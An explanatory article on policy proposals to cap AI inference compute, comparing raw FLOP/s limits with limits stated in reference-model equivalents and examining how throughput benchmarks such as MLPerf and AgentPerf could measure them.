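# Limits on AI inference measured in reference-model equivalents

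## What is a cap on inference compute, and why tie it to a reference model?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a question or a piece of program code. It follows training, which sets the model's weights (the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input). Both require large amounts of computation, or "compute", on specialised chips. A cap on inference compute limits the computation that an operator may use to run AI systems. The caps that policy writers have proposed limit the rate of that computation.

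Caps on inference compute respond to the concern that a model can get more done without becoming more capable. An operator can complete more work per day with the same weights by running the model faster or running more copies of it. In *Keep the Future Human*, a Future of Life Institute essay that argues against building AI more capable than people, Aguirre (2025) calls for hard caps on computation in both training and operation, partly to stop AI from "operating too quickly".

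Such a cap limits computation, which is an input, and engineers regularly find ways to get more AI work out of the same amount. As Aguirre acknowledges, a limit that stays at one number therefore becomes looser over time without anyone amending it. One possible remedy is to state the limit in units of work, measured against a reference model with frozen weights and a published test configuration.

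### Tokens, FLOP and FLOP/s

A language model processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It typically produces an answer one token at a time, and the hardware performs a very large number of multiplications and additions for each token. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, which JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) describes as a basic calculation between two numbers.

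The abbreviation FLOP covers two quantities that are easy to confuse. A number of FLOP is an amount of computation, as litres are an amount of water, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a rate. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) warns about the confusion because in some texts only a capital S separates "FLOPs" from "FLOPS". The amounts are so large that writers use powers of ten, such as 10^18, which is a 1 followed by 18 zeros. Hardware that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s performs 10^25 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

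The thresholds now in law apply to total training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes a set level. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives that level as 10^25 FLOP and notes that the threshold attaches no obligation to inference. The same was true of the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in US Executive Order 14110, since revoked. These thresholds do not limit how fast an operator may run a finished model.

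Several writers regard this as a gap. In Ansari's round-number example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference, by sampling many answers or reasoning for longer. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, likewise argues that models below the training threshold can match frontier capability with extended inference, and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that compute thresholds may become less useful as inference drives performance. Even so, some proposals much stricter than the AI Act also put their main thresholds on training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, describes a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, that would prohibit training runs above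 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare those above 10^22.

### The published rate caps

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* contains the most fully specified cap on the rate of inference. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes a hard limit on the compute rate of AI outputs, starting at 10^20 FLOP/s and "adjustable as appropriate". Operators at or above 10^18 FLOP/s would have to report their figures to a regulator. A note to the chapter equates 10^18 FLOP/s, very roughly, with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips doing inference, or 100 of the newer B200s. On the H100 figure, the hard limit is about 100,000 chips.

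In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, compare treaty proposals. They attribute a lower pair of thresholds (a strict limit of 10^19 FLOP/s and a licensing requirement from 10^17) to Miotti and colleagues, citing the April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*. The published summary of *A Narrow Path* sets out the plan's aims, beginning with a 20-year halt to the development of superintelligence, but gives no figures in FLOP/s, so the attribution rests on Koopmanschap and Barten's table. The table reproduces Aguirre's four thresholds correctly, but it lists both sets of rate limits under "processing speed" and doesn't show whether Miotti and colleagues meant theirs for inference alone.

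Both proposals pair their rate limit with the same cap of 10^27 FLOP on total computation. Hardware running continuously at Aguirre's limit would reach that cap in about 116 days, while hardware running at the lower limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would take more than three years.

The cap of 10^20 applies to the "Inference Compute Rate", which the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define in two steps. "Output Compute" is all the computation that could have affected a given AI output, including the training of every model involved. The Inference Compute Rate is the increase in Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them. Training counts equally in both outputs, so it cancels out, leaving the computation spent on producing the new output. For a single network working at a steady pace, Aguirre approximates the rate by the total speed of the computing cluster that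 runs it.

The definition and the approximation can give different results. Suppose a chatbot takes 10 seconds to write a reply that uses 2×10^14 FLOP. That conversation runs at 2×10^13 FLOP/s, one five-millionth of the hard limit. A cluster running five million such conversations at once would be exactly at the limit if the regulator counted the whole cluster, but far below it if the regulator counted each conversation as its own series of outputs. Aguirre's chapter refers to limiting "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)", which suggests that models exchanging messages should count together. It is less clear whether unrelated users who merely share hardware should. Counting the whole cluster is far easier to check, and the arithmetic below assumes that reading.

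### Why Aguirre chose compute

Aguirre favors limiting compute mainly because such a limit can be enforced. An international limit has to be verifiable, and he wants it to be as unambiguous as possible. Software is hard to limit this way because people can copy it almost for free, move it across borders easily and change it instantly. Chips are scarce and expensive, their output is comparatively easy to quantify and audit, and very few firms can make them. *Keep the Future Human* compares chips to enriched uranium, but adds that they have an advantage for control because manufacturers can build security features into them.

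The same chapter calls a compute or inference limit "a somewhat blunt tool", since compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk that regulators care about. The justification is that a very imperfect proxy that inspectors can verify makes a better backstop than a precise concept they can't. Anyone who proposes a different unit has to answer that argument, because a more relevant unit could be harder to verify.

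### What 10^20 FLOP/s buys

The weakness of the proxy shows up as soon as one converts the cap into tokens. A parameter is another word for a weight, and a model's active parameters are those that take part in producing a given token. (Some designs, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters each time.) A common rule of thumb puts the cost of a token at about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The most that a cap can yield is then:

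tokens per second = FLOP/s ÷ (2 × active parameters)

A model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 2×10^11 FLOP per token, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows at most 5×10^8 tokens per second. If a developer produces an equally able model with a tenth of the active parameters, each token takes a tenth of the compute, and the same cap allows 5×10^9 tokens per second. The cap then permits ten times as much AI work, although the operator has bought no chips and broken no rule.

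The table applies the formula to all four published levels. The chip counts scale up or down from Aguirre's rough figure of 1,000 H100s for 10^18 FLOP/s.

| Published level | FLOP/s | H100 chips, roughly | Most tokens per second, 10^11 active parameters | Most tokens per second, 10^10 active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 | 100,000 | 5×10^8 | 5×10^9 |
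| Strict limit of Miotti and colleagues, per Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^19 | 10,000 | 5×10^7 | 5×10^8 |
| Reporting level, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 | 1,000 | 5×10^6 | 5×10^7 |
| Licensing level of Miotti and colleagues, per Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^17 | 100 | 5×10^5 | 5×10^6 |

The smaller model produces as many tokens under the strict limit of Miotti and colleagues as the larger model does under Aguirre's limit. A tenfold improvement in models is therefore enough to cancel the difference between the two proposals.

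These figures are upper limits, and real systems fall well short of them. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the weights from memory as well as multiply them, and the fetching is usually slower. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) reports that an H100 using 8-bit numbers can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Each weight takes up one byte and needs only two operations, so a chip serving a single conversation uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Operators raise this share by batching, which means serving many conversations with each pass through the weights.

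A cap can also loosen without a new model. If a regulator counts the cluster's rated speed, as Aguirre's approximation implies, better serving software lets the cluster produce more tokens while the declared FLOP/s stays the same.

Converting a chip count to FLOP/s depends on the number format, because chips typically run faster on shorter formats. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 8-bit format, so about 505 chips reach 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre's estimate of 1,000 chips probably assumes a longer format. A legal cap would have to specify the format, or operators and inspectors could get figures that differ by a factor of two for the same building.

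### Aguirre's concession

Aguirre anticipates much of this. *Keep the Future Human* lists among its plan's drawbacks that algorithmic improvements could eventually make a lower limit necessary, or could make the amount of computation "largely irrelevant", in which case regulators would need rules based on risk or capability. In a note, he cites a study that found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems followed the same path, he writes, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long."

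At that pace, a tenfold gain takes about two and a half years and a nearly hundredfold gain takes five. To hold the permitted amount of AI work constant, a regulator would have to lower the hard limit over five years from 10^20 to about 10^18 FLOP/s, the level at which Aguirre's reporting duty begins. The figure is only suggestive because it comes from image recognition. Progress in language models may be faster or slower, and may produce more capable models rather than models of the same ability that need less compute.

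The usual answer in the literature is to let an institution lower the compute threshold. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a moratorium on training above 10^24 FLOP and would have an international body update that threshold. It notes that new techniques regularly make AI systems more powerful at a given level of compute. Aguirre's plan includes a similar power. This can work, but each reduction requires a new decision, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold is harder to enforce because smaller facilities are harder to find.

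### The reference-model alternative

A regulator could instead cap the amount of work. It would choose one model, freeze its weights, publish the test conditions, and state the limit as a multiple of what that model delivers. Suppose the reference model has 10^11 active parameters and the limit is 5×10^8 of its tokens per second, the most that 10^20 FLOP/s can yield. An operator that switches to an equally able model a tenth the size reaches the limit at 10^19 FLOP/s and can't use the other nine-tenths of its computation to produce more output. The law still permits the same amount of work, without any change to the number in it. This works only if the regulator counts the standard work that the operator's own systems complete. A limit based only on what the hardware would deliver if it ran the reference model would not reflect the switch to the smaller model.

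Tying the cap to a reference model makes compliance harder to measure. An inspector can estimate FLOP/s from a chip count and a data sheet. To establish that two models are "equally able", someone has to test both on tasks someone else has chosen, and an operator has a strong incentive to make its model do badly on the test.

No worked-out proposal or law appears to contain a limit of this kind. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare specify thresholds, which are in total FLOP, FLOP/s or, in one case, chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold in chips and would monitor hardware from the equivalent of 16 H100s. This resembles the reference-model idea because it uses a familiar machine as the yardstick, but it measures hardware and does not account for better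 models.

Token counts are also widely used. Ansari finds that the major commercial providers already meter the tokens in each request and cap each customer's throughput. Aguirre mentions tokens as a possible unit for licences that would let a user run a set amount of inference before asking for permission again. In each case, a token from a small model counts the same as a token from a large one. None of the twenty inference-stage mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy, as the paper describes them, converts one model's output into units of another's.

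## What exactly would a reference-model limit count?

A limit of so many tokens per second "of the reference model" could refer to either of two figures, neither of which has an established name. The first, called the "capacity index" here, is the rate at which an operator's machines would produce tokens if they all ran the reference model. The second, called the "output index", is the rate at which the operator gets work done with the models it actually uses, expressed as a multiple of the reference model's rate.

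### The capacity index

The capacity index adds up an operator's machines, each weighted by its speed on the reference model:

capacity index = sum over machine types of (number of machines × tokens per second one machine would deliver running the reference model)

The operator need never use the reference model outside the test that supplies the last term.

The closest published calculation is a supply forecast, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model. It assumes requests of 8,000 tokens, answers of 1,000 tokens and at least 35 tokens per second for each user. Under those conditions, a rack of 72 GB200 chips delivers about 400,000 tokens per second, so the 27,000 racks sold deliver about 11 billion. Another 21,000 racks of the newer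 GB300 bring the total to 20 billion. With requests of 128,000 tokens, the same racks deliver 500 million, so a legal limit would have to specify the test conditions.

Epoch AI projects that this capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model. Like a capacity index, the projection leaves out improvements in the models.

### The output index

The output index compares completed work:

output index = standard tasks the operator completes per hour at the set quality ÷ standard tasks one standard installation of the reference model completes per hour

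A standard installation is a specified set of machines running the reference model on a specified version of the serving software. The machines, model and software must all stay fixed. If the regulator updated the installation's software whenever operators updated theirs, the gain would cancel out and the index would not change.

The quality condition matters because wrong answers can be quick to produce. SPEC, a non-profit that has set standards for computer benchmarks since 1988, warns that a program may finish twice as fast because an error kept it from attempting half the work. An operator's customers also send requests that are not standard tasks. Counting those requests would require conversion factors between models, while the index defined here requires only a test.

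In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) make a similar comparison with a person as the unit. They divide the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number a person processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. They get about 7 million "digital workers" for tasks that AI can already do. Because this method counts tokens, a model that needed twice as many tokens for the same work would count as twice as many workers. The output index avoids this by counting finished tasks.

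A regulator would also have to decide whether to limit the work operators could do or the work they actually do. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a "hardware cap", which limits the chips an actor may own and use, and a "FLOP cap", which limits the operations it performs in a period. For example, a hardware cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s allows five H100s or 16 of the older A100s. The capacity index resembles a hardware cap, since idle machines count in full. The output index would resemble a hardware cap if the regulator tested the operator's systems at full load, or a FLOP cap if it metered their work over a month. The examples below assume full load.

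### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator owns machines identical to one standard installation and runs the reference model on them, completing 100 standard tasks per hour. All three measures start at 1, with raw FLOP/s and the capacity index stated as multiples of their starting values. The operator then installs serving software that doubles throughput for every model, including the reference model. Later it switches to a new model of equal quality that needs a fifth as much machine time per task. It buys no chips during this period.

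| Stage | Tasks per hour | Raw FLOP/s | Capacity index | Output index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better serving software | 200 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More efficient model | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

If the law sets the limit at 5, the operator may carry on as before under a raw FLOP/s cap or a capacity limit, but it has to idle half its machines under an output limit.

Gains of this size are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that one software technique, speculative decoding, raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them in a single pass. Models may also become smaller. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected that the most capable model would shrink from about 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming more able. That fivefold reduction is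 part of a scenario of very rapid progress, so it is a possibility forecasters have considered rather than an observed trend.

### Which changes each measure registers

| Change | Raw FLOP/s | Capacity index | Output index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Rises if the cap uses the chip's rating in the shorter format | Rises only if the test allows the reference model to run in that format | Rises if quality holds |
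| Better serving software | No change | Rises if the software also speeds up the reference model | Rises |
| Smaller model of equal quality | No change | No change | Rises |
| Longer reasoning | No change | No change | Falls on tasks the system could already do; may rise on tasks it used to fail |
| Higher peak ability | No change | No change | Rises only if the suite contains tasks the old system failed |

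The entries for faster chips don't show how much the counts can differ. Dean projects an inference chip for 2027 that equals 100 H100s in arithmetic but 200 in memory bandwidth. A raw FLOP/s cap would count it as 100 H100s, while a capacity index could count it as up to 200. The higher count is closer to what the chip would deliver, because memory speed usually limits serving more than arithmetic does.

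Longer reasoning can reduce the output index even when it improves the answers. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares two variants of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same architecture and size, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. With 50 attempts per problem, the reasoning variant took about 6.5 times as long. It solved about 65% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, against 53% for the direct variant, the largest gain of the three benchmarks. An operator that switched to the reasoning variant could solve problems it couldn't solve before, but its output index would fall because it would solve only about a fifth as many of these problems per hour.

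### Total work, agent speed and number of agents

An AI agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task in many steps. A regulator might worry about how much work an operator's agents do altogether, how fast any one of them acts, or how many act at once. The three quantities are linked:

total tokens per second = number of agents × tokens per second per agent

A limit on total output leaves the operator free to choose how many copies to run and how fast each one runs. Dean calculates both extremes for 1,000 of the projected chips. They could run about 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The slow arrangement produces about 20 million tokens per second in total and the fast one 1.35 million. The fast one produces less because small batches waste much of the hardware.

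The table below uses Dean's two speeds for two invented operators with the same total. Both run the same model.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second per agent | 45 | 1,350 |
| Total tokens per second | 1.35 million | 1.35 million |
| One job of 10 million tokens, each step depending on the last | 2.6 days | 2.1 hours |
| 30,000 separate jobs of 45,000 tokens each | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |

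Operator B matches A on work that splits into pieces, because each fast agent can do 30 small jobs one after another. On the long job, B is 30 times faster, and A's extra agents can't help. A does better only when agents spend much of their time waiting, such as for a laboratory result or a reply from a person.

The long job is slow because a model has to finish one token before it can start the next. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a 96-layer model, which can read 32,768 existing tokens in 96 steps because it processes them all together, but needs more than 3 million steps to write that many.

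Experiments suggest that many short attempts often can't replace one long one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) repeatedly sampled a non-reasoning version of Google's Gemma 3 until it had used as many tokens as the reasoning version. Taking a majority vote among the samples helped only slightly on long tasks, far less than reasoning did, though the paper adds that voting works much better in mathematics. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) split fixed budgets into one, two, five or ten attempts and also found large differences between benchmarks. Extra attempts helped only once each had enough compute to make progress, and newer models generally gained less from them.

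A and B score the same on the output index if it is based on many short standard tasks. On the capacity index, B scores about 15 times as high, because it needs all 1,000 of Dean's chips where A needs about 70. A capacity limit therefore makes faster agents use more of an operator's allowance, but it doesn't prohibit them. An operator near the limit could still devote its whole allowance to a few very fast agents.

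A regulator concerned about speed would need a separate speed limit. Aguirre appears to have this concern, since he compares people overseeing superintelligent AI to a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster. His list of possible hardware controls includes a speed limit as well as metering, which restricts the quantity of inference. A regulator that also wanted to limit the number of agents would need a third rule, because a total limit and a speed limit would still permit very many slow agents.

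Conventional computing already separates speed from volume. The SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarks produce two kinds of score, both relative to a reference machine, and neither can be calculated from the other. For the speed score, testers run one copy of a program and divide the reference machine's time by the tested machine's time. In SPEC's example, the reference machine takes 37,556 seconds and the tested machine about 2,956, giving a score of 12.7. For the rate score, testers run several copies at once and multiply the ratio of times by the number of copies.

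### Why a limit on quantity does not limit peak ability

Peak ability means the hardest task a system can do, however long it takes. An operator can raise it without increasing total compute by concentrating that compute on fewer tasks. Suppose a limit allows 1,000 standard tasks per hour. An operator at that limit that devotes a tenth of its machines to one problem for a week uses as much compute on it as 16,800 standard tasks would take. Its capacity index does not change, and it completes fewer standard tasks.

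Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as a fivefold increase in compute for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Giving a model 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then have roughly the same effect as 600 times the pre-training compute. Ord points out that an operator could use as much as 100,000 times the usual inference compute if it did so for only a few important tasks. He also notes that many techniques stop improving with more compute at some point, although developers were raising those limits quickly.

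*TasteVal* (2026), a more recent paper that compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, found a similar pattern for research tasks. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in four set-ups with increasing amounts of reasoning, and the system's score for research performance rose with the number of tokens it used. In the most intensive set-up, the system could not go idle between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished.

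A total limit forces a choice between using more inference per task and running more copies. According to Ord, a developer that uses 100 times as much inference per task can run only 1% as many copies, or must run them 100 times more slowly. Forecasts often assume that operators will choose more copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, projects AI research effort on the assumption that extra inference compute goes into more instances rather than more compute for each. A total limit would constrain that growth, but it would do little about an operator that needs only one answer, such as a working design for a weapon. A regulator worried about that case would need a separate limit on capability.

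### A system, a facility or a company

A limit also needs a rule for whose machines or work the regulator adds together. Aguirre's plan uses several units. His chapter would cap an "AI system", but the appendices to *Keep the Future Human* would require stricter verification of any high-speed cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s and make the hardware's custodian report the computation done on it. They would also prohibit any "model" that exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s at inference. That prohibition is hard to apply because the same weights can run slowly in one building and fast in another. Ord sees a general difficulty with thresholds that include inference, because they depend on how people use dangerous objects, whereas training thresholds regulate the objects themselves.

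The AI system is the natural unit for a speed limit, but its boundaries are unclear. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) explains why inference compute is hard to assign to one agent. Several agents can work on a problem in parallel, and it isn't always clear where a single run begins and ends. One agent may also store an intermediate result that another agent later retrieves without knowing it came from an earlier run.

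A facility is easier to define and inspect than a company because it has walls and a countable stock of machines, but the company decides what to run. Whether the limit applies to facilities or companies also changes who breaks the law. With a limit of 10 units, a company with four facilities of 8 units each complies if the limit applies per facility, but has more than three times the limit if it applies per company. If two companies each rent half of a 16-unit facility, the facility is over the limit and both companies are under it. Such rentals are common. Dean estimated that OpenAI rented the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s on average during 2024, mainly from Microsoft.

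Renting also affects which index is practical. A company that rents out its machines can report a capacity index from those machines and a test of the reference model. It can't report an output index unless its customers disclose which models they run and how well those models perform, so the customers would have to report that index themselves.

At least one proposal sets an inference limit for each company. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes an annual limit on each company's inference FLOP, equal to its allowance divided by a figure for its FLOP-efficiency. Companies could buy and sell the difference between their limit and their use. Like the output index, this limit adjusts for efficiency, but it applies to a yearly total, so a company could use its allowance in short, fast bursts. Trading would also let one company accumulate far more than its original share.

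The commercial rate limits that Ansari surveys apply to customers and do not cap a provider's total inference. Anthropic's fourth usage tier, for example, allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens per minute. A customer with accounts at several providers can combine them to run a system larger than any one quota allows.

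## How would the reference model's throughput be measured?

The same chips running the same weights can differ in tokens per second by a factor of a hundred, depending on how long the conversations are, how many run at once and how fast each one has to run. Both indices depend on measured throughput, so a legal limit would have to specify an operating point (the full set of test conditions) as well as a model.

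### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it reads the prompt. The chip has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can process them together, fetching each weight from memory once and using it for thousands of tokens. During decode the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can read from its memory) usually limits decode.

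Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, express the difference as "operational intensity", the number of operations a chip performs per byte it moves. They recommend separate machines for each phase because the two differ so much on this measure, and expect more specialised chips to follow NVIDIA's planned Rubin CPX, which only does prefill. Such chips would complicate the capacity index, which adds up the rates of individual machines, because a prefill chip can't generate answers by itself. The regulator would have to test it together with the machines that do.

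Batching lets many conversations share each fetch during decode. An operator can keep adding conversations until the arithmetic units are fully busy or the memory is full.

### A 70-billion-parameter example

Suppose the reference model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and has 70 billion of them. At 8 bits each parameter takes up one byte, so the weights occupy 70 GB. The accelerator moves 3.35 TB per second and performs 2×10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the ratings of an H100. Two simple bounds follow:

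one conversation: bandwidth ÷ size of weights = 3.35×10^12 ÷ 7×10^10 ≈ 48 tokens per second

all conversations together: FLOP/s ÷ (2 × parameters) = 2×10^15 ÷ 1.4×10^11 ≈ 14,000 tokens per second

The second figure is about 300 times the first, so roughly 300 conversations would have to share each pass before arithmetic became the limit. Memory capacity runs out long before that. The chip keeps a "KV cache" for each conversation, which stores intermediate results for every token so far and saves reprocessing the whole text at every step. If the accelerator has 80 GB of memory, the weights leave 10 GB for these caches. In a model with an architecture like that of Meta's Llama 3 70B, with the cache also at 8 bits, each token takes up about 0.16 MB, so the 10 GB holds about 61,000 tokens across all conversations.

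| Tokens held per conversation | Conversations that fit | Most tokens per second, each | Most tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 122 | 42 | 5,100 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 42 | 1,260 |
| 8,000 | 7 | 42 | 300 |
| 32,000 | 1 | 45 | 45 |

As contexts lengthen, total throughput falls more than a hundredfold. The speed of each conversation hardly changes, because at every step the chip reads the weights and all the caches, which together nearly fill the memory. Agents are near the low end of this throughput range. Zhao and Liu report that a coding agent's context can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens, and in some cases to more than a million. A single conversation of 300,000 tokens would need 49 GB of cache here, nearly five times the space available. They add that the standard analysis of chip performance covers only arithmetic and bandwidth, and so misses systems that run out of memory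 first.

Throughput also depends on how an operator groups its chips. If two of these accelerators share one copy of the model, they have 90 GB left for caches, compared with 10 GB each if they hold separate copies. The pair can hold 274 conversations of 2,000 tokens and produce up to about 11,500 tokens per second, nine times as much as one accelerator. An operator that declared its chips one at a time would therefore understate their throughput by a factor of more than four. To prevent this, the "machine" in the capacity index has to be a complete installation of a stated size.

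Serving more conversations at once raises the same pair's total output but slows each conversation. A single conversation could run at up to 95 tokens per second, while 274 at once get 42 each. If the test required at least 80 tokens per second for every conversation, the pair could serve only 41 at once, and its total output would fall to about 3,300 tokens per second.

All these figures are upper bounds. They exclude the memory used by the serving software, the time chips spend exchanging results, and the computation needed to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. They are also based on the chips' rated bandwidth, which real chips don't reach. Finally, they exclude prefill. Reading a 100,000-token prompt would take this accelerator at least seven seconds, during which it couldn't use its full capacity to generate tokens.

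The bound of 48 can also be too low. It assumes that each pass yields one token, but a pass can yield several with speculative decoding. Storing the weights in 4 bits would double the bound to 96. So a regulator can't calculate the reference model's throughput from a data sheet, and someone has to run the model under agreed rules.

### MLPerf's test conditions

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark suite from the consortium MLCommons, already has rules for measuring how fast systems run a set of fixed models. According to NVIDIA, it holds two rounds a year. Only its closed division resembles a reference-model test, because every entrant there runs the same model. The open division allows a different model, and MLCommons' *Submission Generation* requires those entrants to supply a file that matches their model to the official one.

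MLPerf applies load in several ways, which it calls scenarios. In the offline scenario, the system receives all its requests at once and may answer them in any order, with no limit on how long each takes. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random, and the result is the heaviest load at which the system still meets the limits on response time. For Llama 2 70B, 99% of requests must get their first token within 2 seconds and later tokens at an average of no more than 0.2 seconds each. An interactive version tightens these limits to 0.45 and 0.04 seconds. In the single-stream scenario, the system handles one request at a time, and the result is how long a request takes.

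MLPerf also sets a minimum accuracy. Entrants may run a model in a shorter number format than the original, which saves memory and time, but AIwire (2025) notes that any speed gained this way counts only if the answers still meet that minimum. For Llama 2 70B, the minimum is 99% of the original model's score, with a stricter version at 99.9%. Each submission contains a speed run, a separate accuracy run, and compliance tests meant to catch cheating.

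Measured throughput can depend heavily on the scenario. In the April 2026 round, version 6.0, NVIDIA tested 288 of its GB300 chips on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. According to StorageReview, the system produced 2,494,310 tokens per second offline and 1,555,110 in the server scenario, 38% fewer with the same chips and weights. NVIDIA lists an interactive result of 250,634, but its list draws on several entries, so that result may come from a smaller system. The list also shows another model, GPT-OSS-120B, running slightly faster in the server scenario than offline. An extra latency limit can't speed a system up, so those two figures probably come from different set-ups.

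### The newest rounds of 2026

MLCommons published version 6.1 of MLPerf Inference on 16 September 2026. electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026) reports that the best server result per chip on DeepSeek-R1 was 5.7 times that of a year earlier. The best result for a vision-language model was 2.99 times that of six months earlier. MLCommons attributed these gains to new chips, shorter number formats that still meet the accuracy rules, and better software.

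Press accounts of this round also show that comparisons between chips can vary with the test conditions. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) puts NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system 95% ahead of the GB300, while electrikman.ru repeats NVIDIA's own figures of up to 2.5 times the throughput on DeepSeek-R1 and up to 3.7 times on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. The newer chip draws 2,300 watts against the older one's 1,400, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, so its lead is smaller per watt than per chip.

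MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark in the family, comes closer to what a regulator would need. It tests systems through the interface that customers use, and MLCommons (2026) describes it as a rolling leaderboard to which companies can add results as they have them. The workload in version 1.0, published on 9 November 2026, consists of coding and office tasks for agents. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the median context in the longer sessions grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. During the speed run, the benchmark compares the agents' tool calls (requests to run other programs) with reference values to detect systems that gain speed by giving worse answers.

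NVIDIA compares two of its systems on the open model Kimi K3. For each system, it uses a run in which users got at least 50 tokens per second on average.

| | Vera Rubin (provisional) | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

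The new system is 11 times better per kilowatt, the comparison NVIDIA makes, and 28 times better per chip. MLCommons had not yet verified the Vera Rubin result. The 50-token floor affects both ratios. A GB300 run with more requests at 49 tokens per second each might have had a much higher total throughput, but it wouldn't have qualified. If a regulator set a floor just above what one kind of chip can comfortably reach, that chip's measured throughput would be very low, and its owners could hold far more of those chips under the cap.

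### AgentPerf and its normalisation

*AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and services, describes a benchmark built entirely around agents. Its test material comes from real coding sessions in which open models tried to fix problems in public software projects. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000. After each tool call, the simulated agent waits as a real one would for a program to run, typically for about a second and at most for five. Artificial Analysis gives participants 500 sessions for tuning but keeps the full test set private so that they can't tune for the exact questions.

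The benchmark runs each system with different numbers of agents at once and keeps the runs that no other configuration beats on both total throughput and speed per agent. These runs form a curve of operating points, from which readers can pick the speed they care about. By default, the charts use the speed that three-quarters of requests reach or exceed. A regulator could publish curves like this for every type of machine, but the law would still have to specify which point to use.

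Artificial Analysis reports total throughput per megawatt of measured chip power, per chip, and per dollar of hourly rental cost. The per-chip figure suits a capacity index best because an inspector can multiply it by the number of chips, provided they are grouped as they were in the benchmark. The per-megawatt figure would help an inspector who can see a building's power supply but not its racks, although AgentPerf measures only the power used by the chips and their memory, not by cooling or other equipment. The per-dollar figure would be no use for a legal limit because it changes with market prices.

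AgentPerf counts input as well as output tokens, including prompt tokens whose results the system already holds in its cache. In agent work, most prompt tokens are cached. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents an open benchmark of long coding sessions in which systems find more than 95% of the input in the cache. If an agent sends 100,000 tokens of history and the model writes 500 more, AgentPerf counts 100,500 tokens, while a count of output alone gives 500. Either count can be a reasonable measure of a system's load, but a limit set in one can't be compared with a limit set in the other.

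### Faster software on the same chips

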